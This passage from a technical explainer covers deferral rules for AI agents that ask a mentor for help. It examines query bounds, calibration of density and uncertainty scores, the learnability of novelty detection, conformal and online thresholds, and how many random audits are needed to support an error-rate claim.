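Here $T_{\epsilon,h}$ counts only the episodes in which the mentor's most likely actions would lead to a nearly undecided state at step $h$. For example, a driving instructor may be unsure what to do in situations that only a learner would get into, but those situations don't count. With 20 steps, the same linear class and no undecided states, the bound is about 14 million queries over a million episodes, which contain 20 million decisions. Over a hundred million episodes, the bound falls below 1 percent of decisions. Asking is still far better than watching in problems constructed by Sekhari and colleagues, where an agent that only observes a noisy mentor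 needs on the order of $2^H$ demonstrations.

They also prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. For one class of $\sqrt T$ functions, any agent that asks fewer than $\sqrt T$ times has regret of at least $\sqrt T$ on some problem. This is discouraging for neural networks, because a network flexible enough to change its output at any one of a million inputs without changing it at the others has an eluder dimension of around a million, like the lock.

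### Adding answers in one region

A designer who has no proof that a signal falls as the agent learns can still test whether it does. For the mushroom agent, the region of inputs to test might be brown caps photographed in poor light.

1. Set aside 200 labelled photographs from this region and 200 from a region that will receive no new answers. Never use them for fitting.
2. Add mentor answers in the first region until there are 10, then 30, 100 and 300.
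3. After each addition, refit the score in the way the deployed agent would, including any retraining and any change of threshold.
4. On both sets, record the average signal, the share of inputs that would trigger a query, and the agent's error when it answers alone.
5. Repeat the final fit with every training example and answer entered twice.

The set-aside photographs matter because memorization alone could lower the score at the added inputs. For a density score, the table below uses the negative log density as the signal, so a high value means uncertainty.

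| Signal in the region | Error in the region | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The signal tracks learning in this region |
| Stays high | Falls | The agent has learned but will keep asking |
| Falls | Stays high | The agent will act alone and make errors |
| Stays high | Stays high | The answers have not helped yet, so asking is still reasonable |
| Rises | Falls | Learning makes the agent ask more |

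The third pattern has two common causes, and the designer can tell them apart by asking the mentor about the same photographs twice. If the answers differ, the error comes from noise, which more answers cannot remove. If they agree, the features or the function class probably cannot express the difference between the mushrooms.

The second region shows whether the change is local. If the signal falls as much there, it depends on the total amount of data rather than on where the mentor has answered. If it rises there, answers in one place cause queries in another, as happened when the third species lowered the density of the first two.

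A fitted Gaussian fails the duplication step by construction. The elliptical width passes, and it also lets us check the code exactly, because an input with $n$ answers must have a width of at most $1/(\lambda+n)$. A good result in one region is evidence only about that region, but a query bound has to cover every sequence of inputs.

### Measurements on trained networks

Mukhoti and colleagues reported that feature density rises with more data. They trained networks on 10, 20 and 100 percent of CIFAR-10, and the average log density of the test images rose from −1,715 to −1,290 and then −325. As the training data increased, the disagreement within an ensemble of five networks fell from 0.457 to 0.048.

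The rise in density is hard to interpret because each network had its own features. The networks were ResNet-18s, which usually have 512 features, and doubling the scale of that many features lowers every log density by 355 without changing anything about the data. In addition, 10 percent of CIFAR-10 is only 500 images per class, too few for an invertible covariance matrix in 512 dimensions. The same problem probably explains why the average log density on Dirty-MNIST was about $-3\times10^{14}$ with 1 percent of the data and −1,279 with 10 percent.

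Even with fixed features and Gaussian data, adding examples raises the estimated density of test inputs for a while, because the covariance estimate improves. In 512 dimensions, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of a new input is about 1,053 when the class has 1,000 examples and 571 when it has 5,000. With more examples, it levels off at 512. A designer could mistake this temporary drop for one that continues as data is added.

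Recent measurements of other signals mostly show the expected fall. *JUCAL* (2026) found that its estimate of epistemic uncertainty clearly fell as training observations were added. It also warns that "more data" is ambiguous, because more labelled examples reduce epistemic uncertainty while more measurements per example tend to increase it. *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026) found that estimates for wind power forecasts fell and then levelled off, and that ensembles needed less data to stabilize than a Bayesian network did. *Conformalized Generative Bayesian Imaging* (2025) trained four versions of an image-reconstruction model on datasets of different sizes and also found that uncertainty fell as the datasets grew.

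Uncertainty does not always fall with more training data. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) compared several classifiers and found that average uncertainty on familiar test data rose for only one, evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs an estimate of how much evidence it has. For the rest, it fell or stayed constant. On unfamiliar inputs, the other deep-learning methods had an uncertainty of about zero at every training size, so an agent using them would never have asked for help. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) retrained models on 1 to 100 percent of their data and found that estimates of epistemic uncertainty did not always fall. Estimates of noise rose, although the noise itself had not changed.

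These experiments vary the size of the whole training set, so they don't show whether a signal decreases in the region where a mentor has answered, which a query bound requires.

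## Checking that the score is calibrated and survives a change of inputs

Even if a signal falls wherever the mentor has answered, a designer may not be able to tell from it how often the agent is wrong. For example, a log density of −5 for a photograph does not give the chance of an error. A signal is calibrated if its probabilities of error match the observed frequencies, so that the agent is wrong on about 10 percent of the inputs assigned a 10 percent probability of error. A log density must be converted into a probability of error before it can be calibrated in this sense, and the conversion may stop working when the inputs change.

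### Why a log density has no probability scale

A density is probability per unit of volume, so rescaling the features shifts every log density by the same amount. This does little harm, because the inputs keep their order and the designer can shift the threshold by the same amount.

A nonlinear change of features can reverse which of two inputs seems more novel. Suppose an agent has one positive feature $z$ with density $e^{-z}$. The density is 0.990 at $z=0.01$ and 0.050 at $z=3$, so the input at 3 seems more novel. If the network outputs $\ln z$ instead, the density becomes $ze^{-z}$, which is 0.0099 at $z=0.01$ and 0.149 at $z=3$. Now the input at 0.01 seems more novel, although both densities are exact and describe the same inputs. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows that this problem affects a variety of density-based detectors, and argues for building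 in prior knowledge about what counts as an anomaly.

Percentiles are easier to read than log densities. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) converts scores to percentiles before combining them, because a language model's perplexity and Mahalanobis distance are on different scales. It treats such distances as signs of how familiar an input is, rather than of confidence in an answer. An input at the 5th percentile of density is unusual, but the agent may still be right about every input like it.

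### Converting density into an error rate

To get an error probability, the designer needs labelled inputs that were not used to fit the network or the density. Histogram binning groups these inputs into bands by density and uses the network's error rate in each band as the error probability for new inputs in that band.

Isotonic regression also assumes that the error rate stays the same or rises as density falls. If a group has a higher error rate than its lower-density neighbour, the method merges the two and uses their combined error rate. It normally starts with each input as its own group, but the table uses five bands to illustrate the idea. The data are the 1,000 mushroom photographs from the section on conformal abstention, where the 100 photographs with the highest density were dark pictures in which the two species look the same.

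| Band | Photographs | Wrong | Binned error rate | Isotonic error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Densest | 100 | 50 | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Second | 300 | 8 | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| Third | 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| Fourth | 150 | 70 | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Sparsest | 150 | 130 | 86.7% | 86.7% |

Isotonic regression merges the first three bands because the 50 percent error rate is higher than the rates that follow it, and this hides the high error rate on dark photographs. With the binned rates, an agent that asks for help whenever the error probability exceeds 20 percent acts alone on 600 photographs and gets 20 wrong. With the isotonic rates, it acts alone on 700 and gets 70 wrong. A designer should look at the binned rates first and use isotonic regression only if they rise steadily as density falls.

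Binning needs a lot of data. With 12 errors in 300 photographs, the true error rate could be as high as 6.4 percent at 95 percent confidence. To show at the same confidence that a band's error rate is below 1 percent, the designer needs 299 photographs with no errors.

### Ranking errors and stating their probability

A perfectly calibrated score can still be useless for deciding when to ask for help. The agent is wrong on 270 of the 1,000 photographs, so a score of 27 percent for every photograph is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish the photographs the agent gets wrong from the ones it gets right. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about class probabilities. A score can also rank the errors perfectly without being calibrated. If it is 0.51 for every wrong answer and 0.49 for every right one, neither number is close to the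 true frequency of errors.

Recalibration often leaves the ranking unchanged. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) splits the gap between a real abstaining classifier and a perfect one into several parts, and shows that monotone recalibration does not change the part caused by bad ranking. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax, can reorder inputs slightly. Binning improved the order in the table by moving the dark photographs, but it also gives every photograph in a band the same value, which erases the order within it.

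The guarantees in the earlier sections differ in what they need.

| Promise | Good ranking of errors | Calibrated error probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong answers (KWIK) | Not enough | Not enough, because each answer needs a certificate |
| Closeness to a mentor (the imitator) | Not enough | Not enough, because the rule uses the mentor's action probabilities |
| Few irreversible errors (the distance rule) | Not enough | Not enough, because the rule needs a nearby answer with the same action |
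| Limit on the joint error rate | Saves queries | Not needed |
| Limit on the selective error rate | Needed for a strict target | Not needed |
| Lowest total cost at a known price per query | Needed | Needed to read the threshold off the price |

Calibration cannot replace a KWIK certificate because an agent that answers a million inputs, each with a correctly stated error probability of 1 percent, makes about 10,000 errors. Calibration is most useful when the designer knows how bad a query is compared with a wrong answer. If a query is a fifth as bad, the agent should ask whenever the error probability is above 0.2. With the binned rates, this rule leads to 20 errors and 400 queries per 1,000 photographs, which together are as bad as 100 wrong answers. With the isotonic rates, the total is equivalent to 130 wrong answers.

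### The 2021 test under gradual shifts

In 2021, Janis Postels and colleagues tested whether single-network uncertainty scores still identify errors as the inputs gradually change. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* calls this property calibration, but it measures only how well the scores rank predictions, because most of the scores are not probabilities. One measure is an AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones, rather than novel inputs from familiar ones. The other, rAULC, is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

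They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and tested them on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. They also trained networks to label every pixel of a street scene. They applied the same corruptions to Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs. In CARLA, a driving simulator, they trained on midday scenes, then lowered the sun step by step until it was below the horizon and increased the rain in four steps. Each result is an average over five runs.

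Of the methods in the table of AUROCs, Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with random units switched off. SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, and MIR fits a density to features that the network must also use to reconstruct the input.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
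| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| MIR | 0.790 | 0.726 | 0.729 | 0.744 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | – | – | – |
| DDU density | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

On CARLA, the DDU density was a slightly worse uncertainty signal than a random number (rAULC −0.038). An agent that used it would have asked for help with the wrong pixels. The DDU classifier was still as accurate as the plain one on clean CIFAR-10 images, and the single-network methods were competitive at detecting novelty.

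Postels and colleagues attribute the result to the features. A position in feature space is informative about whether a prediction is correct, but features also vary in ways unrelated to correctness. SNGP, which derives its uncertainty from its predictions, did much better. Postels and colleagues describe it as consistently beating softmax entropy, although it was just behind on CARLA. Stronger regularization of the features did not reliably help, and of the four methods tested for this, only MIR's ranking clearly improved.

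The study tested only DDU's density, but the full DDU method also uses softmax entropy to catch ambiguous inputs. The comparison is therefore a fair test of a deferral rule that uses only the density, but it puts the full method at a disadvantage.

### What newer evaluations show

The newer evidence is mixed. In 2026, Hofman and colleagues let ImageNet classifiers abstain on a growing share of inputs and measured accuracy on the rest. A plain network was highly competitive. The methods that beat it represented uncertainty in several different ways, so how the underlying ensemble was built seemed to matter more than how uncertainty was represented. For methods that define total uncertainty, which combines noise and lack of data, Hofman and colleagues used it to rank inputs, so the comparison was not designed to test density by itself.

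*SpatialUQ* (2026) found the opposite order from Postels and colleagues in a test of failure detection for vision models. The DDU score reached AUROCs of 0.763, 0.754 and 0.763 under three increasingly strict definitions of failure, while softmax confidence and entropy did poorly. The Mahalanobis score's AUROCs matched DDU's to four decimal places, which suggests that the two scores ranked the test inputs identically.

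*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) reports how well several scores detect novel images rather than errors. The Mahalanobis score reached 0.820 on images similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.920 on dissimilar ones, while the largest softmax probability reached 0.859 and 0.909. The distance to the nearest training examples beat both, with 0.887 and 0.934, but it requires storing the features of every training example. A threshold on the Mahalanobis score that accepted 95 percent of familiar images also accepted 58 percent of the similar novel ones.

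These results do not support a general rule about how well density ranks errors. A designer has to measure this on the actual task, with corruptions or conditions like those the agent will meet.

### Why an error rate fitted to old inputs goes wrong

Converting density to an error rate averages over the inputs that fall in a band of density scores. Suppose one band contains 100 photographs of brown caps, 2 of them wrong, and 100 of white caps, 18 of them wrong. The band's error rate is 10 percent. If there are three white caps for every brown one in autumn, the rate rises to 14 percent, although the agent does no worse on either colour and the density scores stay the same. If photographs of a new species fall in the band, the rate can rise to any level.

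Recalibrated softmax probabilities have the same weakness. Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with 16 types of distortion at five intensities. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted validation images, gave small calibration errors under mild distortion, but the errors grew considerably as the distortion became stronger. Ensembles did better at high intensities.

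One response is to use density to correct another signal. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, do this for networks that detect cars and other objects around a vehicle. They fit a density to the feature vectors of correctly detected objects in the training data. For each new detection they standardize the log density to a number $u$ and adjust the softmax temperature $T$ accordingly:

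$$T(u)=T\,\big(1+\gamma\tanh(s\,u)\big),$$

where the calibration step learns $s$, and $\gamma$ limits the size of the correction. A higher temperature makes the network less confident. This improved calibration over standard methods for both camera and laser-scanner detectors, on familiar data and under shifts.

The correction is limited, however. Suppose a network with two classes has raw outputs that differ by 4, so that its confidence is 98.2 percent at $T=1$. With $\gamma=0.5$, the temperature cannot exceed 1.5, so the confidence cannot fall below 93.5 percent, however novel the input is. An agent that asks for help only when its confidence is below 90 percent would never ask about this input.

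### A "probabilistic guarantee" from distance

In *Foundation Models for Logistics Operations*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that turns air freight requests into plans and uses a similar conversion to decide when to ask its user a question. The assistant first decides whether the user wants to look something up, change the database or plan a route. If it gets this wrong, even a perfect solution would address the wrong problem, so it asks for clarification when it is unsure.

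They trained an embedding on 400 labelled requests so that the three kinds form separate clusters. A new request has a distance $d$ to the nearest cluster centre. From another 200 labelled requests, they estimate the share of requests that belong to other classes, the share of those that lie farther than $d$ from the centre, called $F(d)$, and the share of all requests within $d$. The guarantee is

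$$\hat p = 1-\frac{(1-F(d))\cdot \Pr[\text{other class}]}{\Pr[\text{distance}\le d]}.$$

The agent proceeds if $\hat p$ is at least a chosen threshold and otherwise asks for help. The formula is correct in the proof and the main text, but the theorem in the appendix omits the "1 −", so anyone who copied it from there would get the probability of an error instead.

The proof is a correct use of Bayes' rule, but it proves something weaker than the stated goal, a lower bound on the probability that the agent has understood this particular request. The formula gives the share of the right class among all requests within distance $d$, including the many easy ones near the centre. Suppose 100 of the 200 calibration requests belong to the cluster's class, 90 of them within distance 1 of the centre and 10 between 1 and 2. Another 10 requests between 1 and 2 belong to other classes. At $d=2$,

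$$\hat p = 1-\frac{0.1\times 0.5}{0.55}=0.91.$$

An agent with a threshold of 0.9 therefore accepts a request at distance 2, but only half the requests in the outer ring belong to the class.

The formula also fails for very distant requests. As $d$ grows, $F(d)$ falls to 0 and the denominator rises to 1, so $\hat p$ approaches the class's share of all requests. If 95 percent of requests are lookups, a very distant request whose nearest centre is the lookup centre gets a guarantee of at least about 95 percent. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent would accept it even if it were unlike anything in the data.

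There are three more gaps. The proof treats the shares among 200 requests as exact, but with 10 errors in 110 requests, the true error rate could be as high as 15 percent at 95 percent confidence. The formula also estimates whether a request belongs to the class of the nearest centre, but the agent acts on the language model's label, which may differ. Finally, like any calibrated rate, the estimate applies only to new requests drawn the same way as the calibration requests.

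Yang and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Fine-tuning guided by $\hat p$ raised accuracy from 73 to 96 percent, while guidance by softmax confidence raised it to 92 percent. With 200 test requests, that four-point gap is about eight requests. The signal may well be useful, but a designer who wants the number to describe the current request should count errors in a ring around $d$, as in histogram binning, and add a confidence limit.

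### Whether novelty can be detected at all

Plaut and colleagues compared their distance oracle to a perfect novelty detector. Fang, Li and colleagues (*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, 2024) ask when such a detector can be learned. The learner sees only familiar examples and must produce a rule that flags novel ones. The rule's error rate combines false alarms and missed novelties. They call novelty detection learnable if this error rate approaches that of the best available rule as the number of examples grows. The same guaranteed speed of approach must hold for every permitted pair of familiar and novel distributions.

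Without restrictions on the pairs, this is impossible. Suppose familiar cap widths are spread evenly from 0 to 2 cm and novel ones from 1 to 3 cm, so a width between 1 and 2 cm could be either. If 20 percent of new inputs are novel, the best rule treats this range as familiar and is wrong on 10 percent of all inputs. Flagging the range would raise that to 40 percent. If 80 percent are novel, flagging the range is best, and the two error rates are swapped. The training data are the same in both cases, so the learner cannot determine which case it faces. Even with unlimited training data, any learner's error rate is at least 15 percentage points above the best one in one of the two cases.

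Fang and colleagues prove that, even without overlap, detection remains impossible for rules from a class with finite VC dimension if every input would be flagged by at least one rule and the rules can accept arbitrarily many inputs. For ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. A good AUROC can also be unlearnable. For a family of rankings with a VC dimension of 10, about 1,470 possible inputs are enough to make it unlearnable in general.

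In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) reply that this standard is too strict. It requires uniform learnability, which means the same number of examples must suffice for every pair of distributions. Under non-uniform learnability, the learner must still succeed on every pair but may need more examples for some than for others.

A simplified version of one of their constructions shows the difference. Each familiar input carries a serial number from 1 to $n$. One number in that range never occurs among familiar inputs, and the others are equally likely. Every novel input carries the missing number. The learner knows neither $n$ nor the missing number. A rule that accepts only numbers it has seen flags every novel input. With $n=1{,}000$, it also falsely flags about 61 percent of familiar inputs after 500 examples and 0.7 percent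 after 5,000. With $n$ equal to a million, it still falsely flags 99.5 percent after 5,000. So the rule eventually works for any $n$, but no fixed number of examples is enough for every $n$. For any fixed number of examples, Garov and Chaudhuri construct a case in which a fifth of inputs are novel and a learner's expected error rate is at least 20 percent, which is no better than flagging nothing.

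The same idea applies to inputs with distances between them. If every novel input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from all familiar ones, the learner can accept everything within $\tau$ of a training example. It then never accepts a novel input, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as examples fill the familiar region. The problem is non-uniformly learnable in general, and uniformly learnable if the familiar region has a known maximum width. Requiring only that the familiar and novel regions do not overlap, without a minimum gap, does not guarantee even non-uniform learnability.

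One of their positive results is about density. Suppose the familiar density $f$ is positive only where familiar inputs can occur, novel inputs lie outside that region, and $f$ changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance. At a novel input $x'$ the density is 0, so for any familiar input $x$ with $f(x)\ge c$,

$$c\le f(x)-f(x')\le C\,\lVert x-x'\rVert ,$$

and $x'$ is at least $c/C$ away. With $c=0.1$ and $C=0.2$, this distance is 0.5. A learner that knows $C$ can estimate the density and accept the regions where it is high enough.

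DDU's design does not guarantee that these conditions hold. A Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so if the features followed DDU's fitted distribution, familiar inputs could have features anywhere in the feature space, including where novel inputs fall. Feature collapse can also make familiar and novel inputs overlap in feature space when the inputs themselves do not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that the resulting errors are irreducible, because feature-based methods test only whether an input leads to unusual features.

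A designer can measure the false-alarm rate on fresh familiar inputs and keep collecting examples until it is low, but cannot measure the rate of missed novelties with any amount of familiar data. A bound on that rate has to come from an assumption about where novel inputs can lie, such as a gap of known size between them and familiar inputs.

### Reweighting the calibration data

If the inputs have changed but the designer has data on how, conformal risk control can still work. Weighted conformal methods assume that each input has the same chance of each answer as before and that only the frequencies of the inputs have changed. Each calibration input $x_i$ gets a weight $w_i = p_{\text{new}}(x_i)/p_{\text{old}}(x_i)$, the ratio of its new density to its old one. For a new input $x$ with weight $w(x)$, the agent uses the lowest threshold $\lambda$ that satisfies

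$$\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{wrong}(\lambda)} w_i + w(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i + w(x)}\;\le\;\alpha,$$

where $\text{wrong}(\lambda)$ is the set of calibration inputs that the agent would answer alone and get wrong. With all weights equal to 1, this is the condition from the section on conformal abstention.

Suppose the 200 calibration photographs show 100 brown caps and 100 white ones, but in autumn three quarters of the caps are white. Brown caps then have a weight of 0.5 and white ones 1.5. At some threshold, the agent gets 4 brown and 12 white caps wrong. Without weights, the left side is $17/201$, or 8.5 percent, which meets a 10 percent target. With weights, if the new cap is white, it is $(2+18+1.5)/201.5$, or 10.7 percent, so the agent needs a stricter threshold.

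The rule handles unfamiliar inputs sensibly if the weights are right. With 200 calibration inputs of average weight 1, even an error-free calibration set cannot meet a 10 percent target once $w(x)$ exceeds 22.2, so the agent always asks about inputs that have become more than about 22 times as common. It also always asks about a species that never occurred before, because $w(x)$ is then infinite.

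A density score provides at most one of the two densities in this ratio. The designer also needs the density of the new inputs, which requires a sample of them, and errors in either density invalidate the guarantee. In many dimensions, even the exact ratio may be of little use. Suppose 640 independent features each have variance 1, and the mean of each shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation. The weights then vary so much that 10,000 calibration inputs are only about as informative as $10{,}000\,e^{-6.4}$, or 17, unweighted ones. Computing the ratio from a few features or from the score alone avoids this, but then the error rate at each value of those features or the score has to stay the same, and it did not for the band of brown and white caps.

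### Adjusting the threshold during the run

Online methods need no density ratio. They start with any threshold and change it after each input. Gibbs and Candès introduced this approach for prediction sets in 2021 as adaptive conformal inference. A version for abstention uses a score between 0 and 1, such as the percentile of the density, and answers alone when the score is above $\lambda_t$. After each input it sets

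$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(e_t-\alpha),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the agent answered alone and was wrong, and 0 otherwise. An error raises the threshold, and every other outcome lowers it a little.

Adding up these changes shows that the number of errors in $T$ rounds is exactly

$$\alpha T+\frac{\lambda_{T+1}-\lambda_1}{\eta}.$$

The threshold cannot rise much above 1, because above 1 the agent never answers and so makes no errors. With $\alpha=0.1$, $\eta=0.01$ and a starting threshold of 0.5, the number of errors is at most 10 percent of the number of rounds, plus 51, for any sequence of inputs and any score. The error rate is therefore at most 61 percent after 100 rounds and 10.5 percent after 10,000.

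The simple rule limits the joint error rate. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* presents a method called ExAUL that limits the selective error rate instead. An adversary chooses each question after seeing the agent's earlier behaviour, and the agent learns only whether the user liked its response. The method works as follows:

1. It keeps a weight for each of 1,000 possible thresholds and draws one at random in proportion to the weights.
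2. It answers if the score of its answer is at least the threshold, and otherwise abstains.
3. It assigns a loss of 0 to a correct answer, nearly 1 to a wrong one, and slightly more than $\alpha$ to an abstention. In a run of 10,000 rounds with $\alpha=0.1$, the losses are 0, 0.990 and 0.109.
4. It applies the feedback to other thresholds too. If the agent answered, every threshold up to the score would have led to the same answer. If it abstained, every threshold above the score would have led to the same abstention.
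5. It lowers the weight of each of these thresholds according to the loss, with a correction for how likely the agent was to receive this feedback.

Because of step 4, getting feedback on one response instead of seeing the correct answer every time weakens the guarantee only slightly. In both cases, the excess of wrong answers over the target, divided by the number of rounds $T$, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, but the constants are large. For 30,000 rounds, a 5 percent target, 95 percent confidence and an agent that answers half the questions, the theorem allows about 19 percent of answers to be wrong.

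In experiments with GPT-5.4, ExAUL usually did much better than this bound, but its error rate differed greatly between easy and hard questions. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a harder set, over 60,000 rounds with a target of 10 percent. With 20 percent hard questions in a steady mix, 7.0 percent of answers were wrong, and with 80 percent hard questions, 13.8 percent were. Across the mixtures and the two models tested, the error rate was about 5 to 7 percent on TriviaQA and 16 to 21 percent on Natural Questions, which the guarantee allows because it covers only the stream as a whole.

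### Why a long-run average is weak protection against one fatal error

Online methods learn from errors, so they work only if the agent survives its errors. If the delivery robot breaks through the ice, its threshold can still be raised by 0.009, but the robot will no longer be able to use it.

The simple rule even makes such an error more likely after a safe period. In the example above, each round without an error lowers the threshold by 0.001, so after 500 safe rounds it falls from 0.5 to 0. The robot then acts alone on practically every input, including its first frozen lake. The exact formula for the number of errors implies that, as long as the threshold stays within a fixed range, the error rate must approach $\alpha$ from below as well as from above, so the rule keeps lowering the threshold until errors occur.

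A very small $\alpha$ is not enough either. A target of 0.1 percent still allows ten errors in 10,000 rounds. If each error has a one in ten chance of being fatal, the robot survives with probability 0.35. The target also does not determine when the errors occur, so all ten could happen on the first day of frost. The distance rule of Plaut and colleagues avoids this weakness because its bound applies to the robot's chance of surviving the whole run, but it requires the assumption of local generalization and many more queries.

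## Assembling a deferral rule and auditing the claim made for it

A designer builds a deferral rule in six steps: write the promise, freeze the feature map, set calibration data aside, choose the threshold, audit the agent at random, and recalibrate when the audit results drift. Each step relies on the ones before it, so a designer who changes the promise or the feature map must repeat every later step.

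### Writing the promise

A promise needs a definition of an error, a unit to count it over, a limit, a confidence level and a range of inputs. "The agent asks when it is unsure" has none of these. A usable promise for the mushroom agent would be "Of the photographs that visitors take in this park in autumn and that the agent answers without asking for help, at most 1 percent get the wrong species, with 95 percent confidence."

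A guarantee about each step is easily mistaken for one about the whole task. An agent that errs on 1 percent of its steps, independently, completes a 50-step task without an error only 61 percent of the time. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gave its guarantee for whole tasks. In its system, KnowNo, a language model listed four options for a robot's next step. The model then assigned a probability to each of these and to a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The robot kept every option whose probability reached a conformal threshold. If exactly one option was left, the robot carried it out. Otherwise it asked a person to choose before it acted.

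For tasks with several steps, each calibration task was scored by the lowest probability that the model gave to the correct option at any step. Steps within a task depend on each other, but the tasks are independent draws, so the rank argument applies to whole tasks. Every step in the calibration data follows correct earlier steps. The same is true of a new task until its first error, at which point the task already counts as a failure.

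In kitchen trials with a target of 85 percent, the robot ended up with a correct plan 87 percent of the time but completed the task only 76 percent of the time. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out any correct plan. A gap like this between the rate a theorem limits and the failures users notice suggests that the guarantee covers the wrong outcome.

### Freezing the feature map

The designer has to decide which layer supplies the features and when training ends. Any training after that creates a new rule. To detect accidental changes, the designer can store the scores of a few hundred reference inputs and recompute them with every software release. If the scores differ, the features have probably changed.

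Randomness inside the network also needs to be held constant. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) built a density score for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Many of these models start each plan from random noise, so the same image produces different features every time. Seligmann and colleagues used one fixed noise sample for all inputs. When they computed a different novelty score from features produced with varying noise, its area under the precision-recall curve (1 for a perfect detector) fell from 0.73 to 0.49.

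Anything the features leave out also stays out once they are frozen. If the promise covers cracks in the ice, the designer can test for this by training a small classifier to recognize cracks from the frozen features alone. If the classifier does no better than guessing, a density score on those features is unlikely to respond to cracks either.

### Keeping calibration data apart

Each calibration example must be the same kind of unit that the guarantee covers, such as a whole run, and must come from the range of inputs it covers. The designer must also decide how many examples to collect. Seligmann and colleagues used 20 successful robot runs and a false-alarm limit of 5 percent. The conformal rank is then $\lceil 0.95\times 21\rceil = 20$, so the threshold equals the highest score in any of the 20 runs, and one unusual run can raise it so far that the alarm misses most failures. They attribute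 low detection rates on some tasks to such outliers. On one task with blocks, the density score caught only 3 percent of failures.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) used ten calibration runs for each of two real-robot tasks. Ten runs cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or 9.1 percent, unless the alarm never sounds. Their results average over ten limits from 1 to 10 percent, nine of them below 9.1 percent. They also trained their novelty score on the calibration runs, although they note that the guarantee strictly requires separate ones.

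*SAFECAST* (2026) reports that failure detectors for robots can warn late, or not at all, under changed conditions if their calibration data come only from the original ones. To address this, it adds runs with altered images and reworded instructions to both the training and calibration data. If the false-alarm rate on new runs under familiar conditions clearly differs from the rate the designer calibrated for, something has gone wrong at this step.

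### Choosing the threshold

Conformal risk control supplies the threshold for a guarantee on the average error rate. If the guarantee has to hold for the designer's own calibration set, and not just on average over possible sets, the threshold needs a margin. With the 400 examples that Ren and colleagues used, guaranteeing 85 percent success with 99 percent confidence requires calibrating for about 89 percent.

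Danesh and colleagues had to choose thresholds without a mentor, because their agents had access to one only after training. They instead ran simulations in which a weakened agent, trained on fewer tasks, could ask the real agent for help, and they used the threshold that scored highest. Methods that relied on these simulations did best in 14 of 19 environments. This figure may overstate how well the approach works, since they left out environments where they could not build a suitable weakened agent.

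The threshold can also be set from a query budget. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model a larger one as its mentor and chose the threshold that would produce a set number of queries per task. They calibrated on runs in which the small model acted alone. But each answer from the large model changes the situations that follow, and therefore the later scores, so the actual number of queries differed slightly from the target. Calibrating on runs that include queries would avoid this.

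A query rate far from the planned one shows that something is wrong. A signal can be useless even when the query rate matches the plan, so the designer should also run the agent with the same overall query rate but random timing. If the agent does no better with the signal than with random timing, the signal is not helping it choose when to ask.

### Auditing the actions the agent takes alone

Calibration measures errors on old inputs. Measuring them during use requires the agent to ask about some inputs that the score classes as familiar. Each time the rule would let the agent act alone, there is a chance of, say, 1 percent that it records its intended action and asks anyway. (The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues also asks at random, but to train its default learner.) The mentor should answer before seeing the intended action, since people may accept a plausible suggestion too readily.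 The audit finds an error if the mentor then judges that action wrong.

If the true error rate is $p$, then $n$ independent audits all come out clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p=0.01$ and $n=299$ this is 4.95 percent. A designer who finds no errors in 299 audits can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. In general, the number of clean audits required is

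$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The last column of the table is for an agent that acts alone on 9,500 inputs a day and audits 1 percent of them.

| Limit on the error rate | Clean audits needed | Time at 95 audits a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Less than a day |
| 1% | 299 | 3 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 32 days |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 10 months |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 86 years |

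The designer has to fix the number of audits in advance. A plan that tolerates one error needs 473 audits for a limit of 1 percent. Someone who plans 299 audits but extends to 473 after finding one error has a 7.6 percent chance, rather than 5 percent, of approving an agent whose error rate is exactly 1 percent.

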